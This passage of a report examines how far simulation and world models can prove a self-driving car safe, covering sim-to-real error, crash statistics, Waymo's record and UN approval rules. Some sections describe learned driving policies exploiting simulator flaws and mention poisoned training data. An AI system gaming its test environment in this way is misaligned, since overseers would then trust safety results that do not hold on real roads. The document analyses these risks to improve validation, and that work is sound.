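*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared a planner's responses to real camera images and to a world model's versions of the same images. The end points of its four-second plans differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and it made the same choice between going and stopping on 99 per cent of frames. This is stronger evidence than a judgement that the images look real. The remaining 1 per cent could still matter a lot if those frames come just before a collision.

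### Can a fixed test predict a responsive one?

Open-loop tests are much easier to run than closed-loop tests because nothing has to respond to the car, but a good open-loop score often doesn't predict good driving in a closed loop. *WorldOcc* (2026) reports that two common open-loop measures, the distance from the human driver's path and the rate of predicted collisions, correlate poorly with closed-loop results. A more elaborate score, PDMS, also fails to rank planners consistently.

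Small steering errors add up only in a closed loop, which is one reason open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that planning more often did not necessarily close this gap.

Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop results better than others. *Beyond the Benchmark* compared pairs of policies. On most events where the two policies had different closed-loop outcomes, a score based on simulating how the car would follow its plan agreed with the outcome, but a score based on the planned path alone did not. The closed-loop results came from a world model in which the other road users replayed recorded movements, so the study shows only that one simulated test can predict another.

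### World models as test environments

Realistic video can show unrealistic behaviour. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a separate program tracks the road and represents everyone on it as boxes, which the world model turns into camera images. The boxes may follow a recording and not react to the simulated car, so a pedestrian could look convincing while walking in front of it when any real person would have seen it coming.

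*Making the World React Realistically* (2026) measures behaviour separately from image quality. In 288 difficult scenarios, it compares 1,715 moving vehicles with recorded traffic by how close they came to a collision, how sharply they sped up or braked, and how fast they moved relative to other vehicles. This would expose traffic that is generally too polite or too aggressive, but it compares overall statistics, so Urtasun's objection applies here too.

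Objects in generated video may also change or behave inconsistently. NVIDIA tried adding unusual objects by editing the first image of a scene. The program had no box for the new object, so the world model received conflicting information, and the object often looked wrong or moved strangely. NVIDIA then trained a version of the model with some boxes removed at random, which taught it to keep an object in the scene without a box. The videos improved, but a program that records collisions using boxes would presumably miss a collision with such an object, so a car could drive through a simulated mattress and still pass the test.

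Errors build up because a world model generates each image partly from its own earlier ones. *HelloWorld* (2026) notes that the driving policy adds to the problem by steering away from the recorded route, so both the model and the policy move further from real data. In OmniDreams tests, a measure of the difference between generated and real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second drive to 268.4 in the last five. If a policy makes a mistake near the end, the developer has to check whether the images caused it.

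Timing can also be a problem. The four-camera version of OmniDreams generates just over half a second of video at a time, and both the car and the traffic follow their planned paths until the next batch. At 50 km/h, the car travels more than 7 metres before it can react to anything new. A credibility assessment should probably exclude emergency braking from the situations this version can be used to test.

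NVIDIA nevertheless concludes that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world, because four driving policies compared in 501 scenes ranked in the same order in OmniDreams as in NuRec, NVIDIA's simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. NVIDIA counted collisions and other incidents only when the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path, where NuRec's reconstructions are most reliable.

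The comparison is useful but doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because NuRec is also a simulator and nobody drove the four policies on a real road for this test. The ranking was also fairly easy to get right, since three of the policies were the same system with four, two and one cameras, and they performed better with more cameras. The remaining policy, which ranked first, was built from OmniDreams itself. The researchers also compared the two simulators' video further from the recorded path. OmniDreams kept its quality there much better than NuRec, but good video quality doesn't show that the policies would behave in the simulator as they do on the road.

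This leaves the least evidence about rare events. NVIDIA gave rare weather, roadworks and similar scenes extra weight in training, which should help. But as with Waymo's flooded street, developers have few real recordings to check such scenes against. The European Commission requires manufacturers to validate enough scenarios to ensure the toolchain performs the same way outside them. Part 4 doesn't explain how manufacturers could show this for a flood that no car has recorded.

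### When the policy trained in the same simulator

All of these problems get worse if the driving policy also trained in the simulator, because the policy can learn to rely on the simulator's errors. Suppose that when a car pulls out in front of them, simulated drivers start braking after 0.8 seconds, but real drivers take 1.5 seconds. In training, the policy learns to pull out in front of a car that is approaching 5 metres per second faster, as long as the gap never shrinks below 3 metres. On a real road, the other car gets closer by an extra

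(1.5 − 0.8) × 5 = 3.5 metres

before its driver brakes, and hits the self-driving car. A test in the same simulator would show a safe gap of 3 metres every time. Running a million more tests would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning can also exploit a simulator's flaws, as it did with the Tartu cars. A simulator may therefore match the real world well for one version of a policy and badly for the next, if the new version exploits a flaw that the old one didn't. Part 4 allows manufacturers to reuse results from earlier credibility assessments, which is risky if the policy has been trained further in the simulator since then.

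Part 4 has no rule about training and testing in the same simulator. Its closest requirement is to consider how much the simulated results influence the driving system. A simulator used to train the driving policy presumably influences the system a great deal, so an assessor could use this requirement to insist on a full assessment.

Other developers, like Waymo, use one simulator for both training and testing. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a single connection between policy and world model for testing and reinforcement learning. Xiaomi also trains its policy using a world model, and Waabi uses Waabi World for training, testing and evidence of safety. Developers want their policies to practise in the most realistic simulator they have, but a simulator that is good for testing may not be good for training, or the other way round. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) points out that it is still unclear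 whether simulators that score highly for realistic traffic are suitable for training a driving policy.

### Finding the shared errors

Testing in a second simulator can reveal an error in the first if the second doesn't share it. Part 4 similarly recommends comparing different modelling approaches, where possible, to estimate uncertainty. Adding a second simulator is expensive because the developer has to build or buy another toolchain, connect it to the driving system and validate it too. If the two simulators give different results, the developer also needs real data to find out which is wrong.

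Comparing two simulators can reveal errors only in the parts where they differ. In NVIDIA's comparison, OmniDreams and NuRec produced different images but used the same traffic and physics software. If the traffic had braked too quickly in one, it would have done so in the other. Two world models trained on recordings from the same fleet could also have the same gaps.

Another option is to reserve some real scenarios for testing and keep them out of the training data for both the policy and the simulator. The developer then loses some of its most valuable training data, since rare events are what it most needs for both training and testing. Recordings also can't respond to the car, so a closed-loop test requires rebuilding them in a simulator, which may introduce new errors. And the scenarios gradually become less useful as a test if developers keep choosing whichever version of the policy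 scores best on them, because this fits the policy to those scenarios.

Track checks use a real car with real sensors and tyres instead of a simulator. But they are slow and expensive, so a developer can run only a few. They also use dummies and professional drivers, who may not behave like ordinary people in traffic. The sensitivity analysis can identify the assumptions that affect the results most, so the developer can test those on the track.

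A track check might not catch the merging problem, because a professional driver who expects the car to pull out would probably brake sooner than usual. Road recordings would be better, since the developer could measure how long ordinary drivers take to brake when someone pulls out in front of them and compare this with the 0.8 seconds in its simulator. The comparison would be inexpensive, but it would happen only if someone thought to question the 0.8-second figure.

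## How much can simulated driving prove about crash risk?

Fatal crashes are rare, even with human drivers. A common benchmark for the United States is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car could drive millions of miles without killing anyone and still be far more dangerous than a human driver. Even real miles therefore prove less than one might expect. A developer can simulate billions of miles, but a clean record in a simulator proves less than the same record on the road.

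### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

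Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if there are no crashes in n miles, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the crash risk is below about 3/n per mile.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Against a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death, or about 435 million with one death. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the fleets of the time would take decades or even centuries to drive that far, and concluded that test-driving alone couldn't demonstrate safety before release.

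The calculation also assumes that the risk never changes. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, says in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the argument holds only if the car and the way people use it stay the same. A software update changes the car, so on a strict reading, the miles driven before it no longer count.

Even a large fleet would struggle to drive enough miles between software updates. Waymo had passed 220 million driverless miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and had reached 271.3 million by June. At that pace, about 4 million miles a week, it would need roughly 16 months to drive 275 million miles, with no deaths and no updates during that time.

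A developer can argue that miles driven by the old version still count because the new version is no worse. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian methods that combine this kind of prior knowledge with new test results. But the developer needs evidence that the update made nothing worse, and before release most of that evidence comes from simulation.

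### What simulation adds, and where it stops

Simulated miles measure the risk in the simulator. To say anything about the road, the developer has to allow for the simulator's mistakes:

real risk ≤ simulated risk + sim-to-real error.

To see why, imagine that every encounter on the road also takes place in the simulator. The real crashes that the simulator reproduces can't outnumber the simulated crashes, and the ones it misses make up the error term. Simulated crashes that wouldn't happen on the road only make the estimate more cautious.

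Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, calculate limits on a robot's failure rate from simulated runs. Their basic guarantees assume that the simulator matches reality exactly. Other versions allow for a mismatch, but the user has to specify how large it might be, which can't be determined from simulated runs alone.

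Paired runs of the same encounter, one real and one simulated, can show how often a simulator gets the outcome wrong. Suppose a developer has 10,000 randomly chosen pairs in which another car pulls out in front, and the real and simulated outcomes match in every pair. By the rule of three, they could still differ in up to 3 of every 10,000 such encounters. If the encounter arises once every 1,000 miles, the simulator could miss up to 3 crashes in 10 million miles, or 30 in 100 million, which is about 27 times the fatality rate for human drivers.

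Most of those crashes wouldn't kill anyone. If 1 in 100 did, the allowance would fall to 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a quarter of the human rate. But the developer would need evidence for the 1-in-100 figure and would have to make a similar allowance for every other kind of encounter.

More simulation doesn't help with this part of the risk. The table shows the upper limits on crashes per 100 million miles if the simulated car never crashes and the developer still has only 10,000 pairs.

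| Simulated encounters | Simulated risk | Sim-to-real error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 million | 0.3 | 30 | 30.3 |
| 1 billion | 0.0003 | 30 | 30.0 |

(Each limit holds with 95 per cent confidence, so the total holds with at least 90 per cent.)

The developer would need 275,000 pairs to reduce the error term to 1.09 per 100 million miles without assuming what share of crashes are fatal. If it collected them only in ordinary driving, where these encounters arise once every 1,000 miles, it would have to drive 275 million miles. That is the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, so simulation would not have reduced the driving required. Staging the encounters on a test track would be quicker but less like ordinary traffic.

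The pairs are also evidence only about the version of the driving policy that drove them, because a retrained version may exploit a different flaw in the simulator.

Zhao and colleagues give an example with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The developer wants 95 per cent confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but gets only 83 per cent. Doubling the simulated scenarios raises this to 91 per cent, mostly because the simulated near-miss rate happens to go up. If the rate had stayed at 2.25 per cent, the confidence would have reached only 84 per cent. The developer reaches 95 per cent after improving the simulator.

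It then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a near-miss rate between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent. That narrow range is for the rate in the simulator, and the test allowed the real rate to differ by 2 percentage points. The method works much less well for deaths. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a small road sample will usually contain no failures that rare, and a simulator that wrongly produces none would match it perfectly.

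Testing many versions of a policy raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck, a problem Vincent and colleagues also address. Suppose a developer tests 20 unsafe versions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent by 20. The rule of three then becomes roughly a rule of six, so each version needs twice as many clean runs, which is easy in simulation but very expensive on the road.

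### Adding up scenarios

Random simulated driving is mostly uneventful, so developers often test particular scenarios instead. They can estimate the overall risk by multiplying how often each scenario arises, f, by how often the car fails in it, p, and adding the results:

risk = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

With three invented scenarios, the calculation might look like this:

| Scenario | Times per million miles | Crashes per encounter | Crashes per million miles |
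|---|---|---|---|
| A car pulls out in front | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| Another driver runs a red light at speed | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.008 |

The rarest scenario contributes more than half the risk. A developer would hardly ever encounter it by driving at random, but can test it a million times in simulation.

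Simulation can estimate how often a car crashes in a given scenario, subject to sim-to-real error, but estimates of how often each scenario occurs have to come from real roads. A world model can generate an elephant in the street on request, but that doesn't show how often a car will meet one. The risk estimate also omits any scenario that nobody thought of, however dangerous it is. Coverage, which also matters for legal approval, is therefore not a measure of risk. Zhao and colleagues note that a developer can reach 100 per cent on some coverage measure and still not know how likely the car is to crash.

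They also question whether scenario tests are always the best way to find faults. Suppose a developer divides its tests equally among 100 scenarios, and the car has a fault in only one of them. These tests will probably find the fault sooner than random driving would if that scenario makes up much less than 1 per cent of normal driving, and later if it makes up much more. Random driving also tends to find the faults that matter most. In a study of large IBM systems that Zhao and colleagues cite, over 60 per cent of software faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years, so fixing one would do little for safety.

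### Making danger more common

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in a test and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a sudden cut-in happens in 1 drive in 10,000, and the tester makes it happen in 1 in 10. Cut-ins are now 1,000 times too common, so the tester counts each crash that follows one as a thousandth of a crash. More generally, if a drive x has probability P(x) in normal traffic and q(x) in the test, the tester gives a crash in that drive the weight

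P(x) / q(x).

The average of these weights over all test drives, counting drives without a crash as zero, estimates the crash rate in normal traffic.

The hard part is choosing which drivers should do something dangerous, and when. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to make these choices. Most moments in traffic pose no danger, so the network learns almost nothing about crashes from them. The researchers removed these moments from the training data, which in one experiment left less than 1 per cent of the time steps.

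In an accelerated test on a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about 3 times in 1,000 drives, compared with 1.6 times in 10 million in normal simulated traffic. After the results were weighted, the accelerated test and the normal simulation gave matching crash rates. Estimating the rate to within 30 per cent took about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, which made the accelerated test about 2,100 times faster. For longer trips of 25 kilometres, it was about 940 times faster.

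Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic around it. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. With normal simulated traffic, each track would have required more than 20 million drives. The paper's best-known claim, that the method can be 100,000 times faster, comes from these results.

The researchers call their estimates unbiased in the sense that they match the results from normal *simulated* traffic. They built that traffic from recordings of real driving, and it covers only the road layout and moving vehicles, not the weather or roadworks. If the traffic model gives a dangerous manoeuvre a probability of zero, any crash that manoeuvre causes also gets a weight of zero. Importance sampling therefore means much less driving is needed to measure the simulated risk, but it doesn't correct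 errors in the traffic model. The track tests remove one source of error because the car has real brakes and tyres, but the other vehicles weren't physically there, so the car's sensors couldn't detect them.

### A few real tests and many simulated ones

Newer methods use real tests to correct simulated results. In the simplest version, a developer averages the results of many simulated drives, then adds the average difference between real and simulated results from a smaller set of drives run both in reality and in simulation. If the simulator always puts the car half a metre too far from other vehicles, the correction subtracts that half metre.

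*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a refined version to NVIDIA's driving data. It used 138 real drives through intersections, each with a simulated copy, and 781 drives that were only simulated, to estimate how close the car came to another vehicle on average. Adding the simulated drives reduced the variance of the estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, by 82.9 per cent. Reaching the same precision with real drives alone would have required 807 of them.

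The improvement depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results. With n pairs and k extra simulated drives, the variance falls by a fraction of up to

ρ² × k / (k + n).

For this measure, ρ was 0.995, so the simulated results closely tracked the real ones. In the same study's test of a walking robot, ρ was only 0.07, and the extra simulation made almost no difference. Even with unlimited simulation, the fraction of variance removed can't exceed ρ², so a correlation of 0.9 would still leave 19 per cent of the variance.

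*Sim2Val* estimates averages and says that rare, extreme results need separate methods. The sample of only 138 pairs probably includes no serious crashes, which would leave no data for calculating a correlation for crashes.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a related technique, prediction-powered inference, to correct the results of many simulated robot tests with a few real ones. This technique also needs pairs of matching simulated and real tests, which can be hard to make.

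Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid the need for pairs by treating the tests as a series of bets. For each possible failure rate m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that m is wrong. Each real test multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(y − m),

where y is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it succeeds, and λ is a stake that the gambler chose before the test. If m is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rules out any m whose gambler gets that far.

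The method uses simulator results to set the size of its bets, but only real tests determine whether those bets win or lose. A bad simulator therefore makes the answer less precise but doesn't make the 95 per cent guarantee false. The tester can also stop at any point without invalidating the result. In experiments that included real robot tests, the method's range of possible values was about 52 per cent narrower on average than those of other methods, and about 32 per cent narrower with 30 tests or fewer.

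The rule of three applies even to this method. The gambler may never stake so much that one failure would wipe out the money, so each success can multiply it by at most 1/(1 − m). After n successes in a row, the gambler has at most 1/(1 − m)ⁿ, which reaches 20 only if (1 − m)ⁿ is 0.05 or less. That is the equation behind the rule of three, so even a perfect simulator wouldn't reduce the 275 million miles. These methods can save a lot of testing for events that happen fairly often, such as hard braking or near misses, but they can't replace the missing evidence about deaths.

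### Replaying fatal crashes

Developers can also use simulation to test how their car would have handled real fatal crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

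Many fatal crashes start with someone speeding, drunk or distracted, and a computer can avoid many of them by obeying the speed limit and driving normally. The 100 per cent result is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The 82 per cent result comes from a harder test, because the other driver still makes the mistake. But the human drivers in these cases had all failed to avoid a crash, so an ordinary careful driver might also have done much better than they did.

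Waymo therefore also compares its software with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. If the NIEON model avoided 80 per cent of the same crashes, the software's 82 per cent would show only that it was about as good as an attentive person. Waymo uses this comparison in its research and when it decides whether software is ready for release. It has no real-world crash rate for NIEON drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in this attentive state.

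Replays are also subject to sim-to-real error, because their results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces the crash. They include only crashes that humans had, so they won't show new kinds of crashes that the software might cause, for example by stopping suddenly for no reason.

### What Waymo's road record shows

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the areas around San Francisco and Atlanta. The company publishes the cars' crash rates next to an estimate for human drivers in the same places.

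| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that were other people's fault. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal regulator, and human drivers' crashes from police records for the same counties. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. This correction makes Waymo look better, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

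*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), independently reached a similar conclusion. It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies, because they don't publish how far their cars drive without a human.

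This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than the average driver would have been on the same streets. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. The national rate implies only about three deaths over 271 million miles, and it includes motorways and rural roads, so it isn't a fair comparison for city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. The human rates also include drunk and tired drivers, and neither set of figures covers much driving in snow.

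### A new version or a new city

Waymo's record combines the results of every software version it has used without a driver. That is reasonable for measuring the service's performance so far, but the average could hide a bad update. Suppose a retrained policy raised the rate of serious-injury crashes tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 per million miles. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one such crash, which would take more than seven weeks at 4 million miles a week. By then, the new version would have had about three serious-injury crashes on average, and the combined record would still show a reduction of about 90 per cent.

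Waymo accepts that its road record can't show whether a new release is safe, and relies instead on its safety case and pre-release tests. Those tests make heavy use of simulation. The road record lends them some support, since the same process has approved versions that went on to drive well. That support is weaker if the process changes, for instance if Waymo starts training or testing on new kinds of generated scenes.

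Moving to a new city can change both parts of the scenario calculation. Cyclists may be more common, which changes the frequencies, and they may ride differently, which changes how often the car fails. Waymo's results so far are encouraging. Its rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan quoted by Waymo (2026), also thinks this kind of consistency supports the conclusions.

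Consistent results across five areas with little snow are a good reason to expect similar results in a sixth such area, but not in a city with long, icy winters. The developer could simulate a million encounters on snow, but if it had only 100 real ones to compare them with, the simulator could match all 100 and still be wrong in about 3 of every 100 encounters.

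## What must a manufacturer show to win approval under UN, EU, British and Chinese rules?

An authority must decide whether a self-driving car may go on sale long before it has driven enough miles to show how often it kills people. In many countries, including Britain and the members of the European Union, vehicles need type approval. The manufacturer submits a vehicle type, a design it intends to build many times. An approval authority then examines documents and tests sample vehicles, often with help from a testing organisation called a technical service. If the authority approves the type, the manufacturer may sell cars that match it.

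This works well for parts such as headlights, whose brightness an inspector can measure. But no inspector can test a driving policy in every situation it will meet, so the new rules require the manufacturer to argue that its car is safe and the authority to examine that argument. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, includes a report of a UN meeting in March 2026. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the meeting that the UN rules rely less on strict pass-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system (SMS), its safety case and monitoring of the cars in service.

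### Two UN texts

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADS). UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the United States road safety regulator, each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start bringing all or part of such a text into its national rules, or to explain in writing why it can't.

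*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, describes the technical requirements of Regulation 185 and GTR 26 as the same. The section numbers differ by two, so section 7 of Regulation 185 corresponds to section 5 of GTR 26.

After the June vote on Regulation 185, the United Nations notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of about one month, which doesn't match the notice for Regulation 185.

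Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It applies whether or not the system needs a person on board who can take over when asked. A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 171, covers driver assistance.

Because of mutual recognition, it matters which authority does the assessment. In January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for competent authorities also applied to countries that only receive approvals from elsewhere. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. A country may therefore have cars on its roads whose safety cases its own experts have never assessed.

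### How safely must the car drive?

The draft of GTR 26 required an automated driving system to obey traffic rules and to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". It also said that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, quoted these provisions and objected to them. It argued that no definition of a careful driver is precise enough to test a car against, and that a flat ban on causing collisions does not allow for blocked sensors or the limits of physics. It wanted scenario-based tests and a general standard of no unreasonable risk.

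Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that wants tighter regulation, supported the careful-driver comparison but asked how anyone would measure it. Carmakers also want a clearer measure, so approval authorities will probably have trouble applying the standard consistently.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, the law on fully automated vehicles, instead uses a manually driven vehicle as the comparison. The European Commission defines risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with manual driving in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD).

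Suppose human drivers in a city have 4 injury crashes per million miles on average, but careful and competent ones have 2. A robotaxi with 3 would satisfy the EU definition but fail the UN standard. Because of the word "overall", a car could also satisfy the EU definition while injuring more cyclists than human drivers do, if it injured far fewer people in other cars.

### What the authority examines

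The approval authority assesses the company first. Regulation 185 requires an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. If a company trains its driving policy on generated data, an auditor could ask who approves a new version of the world model that generates the data and what the company retests afterwards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that rules about a company's processes don't guarantee any minimum level of safety on the road. This is true because a company with excellent procedures can still build a car that brakes too late.

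The manufacturer therefore also needs a safety case for the driving feature itself. The evidence must come from virtual, track and real-world tests, which the UN texts call pillars.

The manufacturer must show that its simulation toolchain is credible, much as in the EU's credibility assessment. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists changes to GTR 26 proposed in June, shortly before the vote, including one that requires manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations. The company with the night-time robotaxi might record that it hasn't validated its toolchain for heavy rain or children.

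The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls the draft's simulation rules "extremely prescriptive" because some of them cover the qualifications of individual staff. It also complains that the draft doesn't specify how much validation is enough. Both descriptions seem fair, since the rules set out in detail how the manufacturer must work but are vague about the result it must reach. Checking staff qualifications is still sensible, because a tester can easily misuse a good simulator.

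After reviewing the manufacturer's evidence, the assessor may run confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission explanation from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the choice of scenarios depends on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The tests can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. They may also be virtual, within the limits of the toolchain's capabilities.

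A virtual confirmatory test is a weak check if it uses the manufacturer's own simulator, because any errors in the simulator will also affect the assessor's results. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International proposed in April that assessors be able to point out scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence, request more tests and vary the starting conditions. These powers would help assessors find gaps in the manufacturer's list of scenarios, but not errors in its simulator.

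In a September 2026 paper, Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement. Until the members fix this, two authorities could check different things under the same regulation.

### After the car goes on sale

The manufacturer must keep monitoring its cars and report to the authorities. According to Consumer Reports, the draft requires prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Each vehicle needs a data recorder, and the June changes to GTR 26 require it to record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after.

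Carmakers think the thresholds cover too many minor crashes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that "medical attention" could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing after a minor bump because a sensor broke. Consumer Reports wants more information, including how far the cars drive with the system active, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

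Near misses could reveal a bad software update sooner than crashes do. In October, the European Commission presented research on measures of near misses, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study of human drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Time to collision scored 0.832. The measures still need testing on automated cars, which may get into dangerous situations in different ways.

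### How much of the ODD must the tests cover?

Regulation 185 has several paragraphs on coverage, which is how fully a set of tests represents the situations the system will meet. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by a company that sells tools for measuring coverage, sets out the main ones:

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 7.3.2.16(a) | The manufacturer explains how it chose scenarios to give reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries, and states its method, metrics and targets. |
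| 8.3.2.1.2 | The assessor checks that virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case. |
| 8.3.1.4(g) | To count as robust, a safety case needs test evidence with reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions and events, including those at and beyond the ODD's boundaries. |

Real-world testing is one of the three pillars, so Foretellix goes too far when it says that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence". A record of what happened during those miles can be very good evidence, although the total number of miles is poor evidence of coverage.

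The paragraphs leave the manufacturer to choose the metric and the target. Suppose the robotaxi company divides a wider ODD into five kinds of weather, four levels of light and six kinds of road, which makes

5 × 4 × 6 = 120

combinations. Its target is to test 95 per cent of them. It tests 40 on tracks and roads and another 74 in simulation, which makes 114, or exactly 95 per cent. The six it leaves out are heavy rain in the dark, on each of the six kinds of road.

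The company has reached its target but skipped heavy rain at night, which may be the most dangerous condition in its ODD. An assessor could still decide that this is not reasonable coverage, because such conditions are easy to foresee.

Suppose the company tested the other 18 heavy-rain combinations only in simulation, and states in its own documents that the toolchain can't represent heavy rain. Those 18 results shouldn't count, and coverage drops to 96 out of 120, or 80 per cent. The duty to document a toolchain's limits could therefore reduce the coverage a company can claim, provided assessors compare the documents with the coverage figures.

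The coverage percentage doesn't show whether the company trained the driving policy on the same simulated scenes it used for testing, so an assessor who wants to know has to ask. A company that generated 74 kinds of scene and used all of them for both training and testing could report the same coverage as one that kept its test scenes separate.

### What the UN rules say about AI and training data

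Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), describes Regulation 185 as "technology neutral". The rules concern how the car drives and how the manufacturer ensures it drives safely. A policy trained entirely in a simulator has to meet the same standard as one trained on recordings. Training data matters indirectly, through the SMS audit and the safety case.

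UN delegates have argued for years about whether AI needs more than this. In one early discussion, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a Russian expert said that AI was a design feature that needed no design requirements, but also that nobody could verify how well AI systems perform. In 2023 OICA, the international carmakers' association, named "poisoned data" as a major issue, according to the same source. The term usually means training data tampered with to make a network learn the wrong thing. A developer that buys generated scenes from a supplier would need to guard against this too.

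Delegates have agreed more readily about retraining. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that OICA supported requiring approval for a new version of AI software if the software matters to the type approval. A more recent UN working paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says that regulated safety systems don't learn bit by bit on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must verify and validate again before releasing it as a controlled software update. Under that approach, a developer that retrains its policy on extra simulated scenes creates a new version even if it doesn't change the driving code.

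A UN working group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group has collected literature, definitions and examples of how vehicles use AI, and plans to submit the document formally for the World Forum's June 2027 session.

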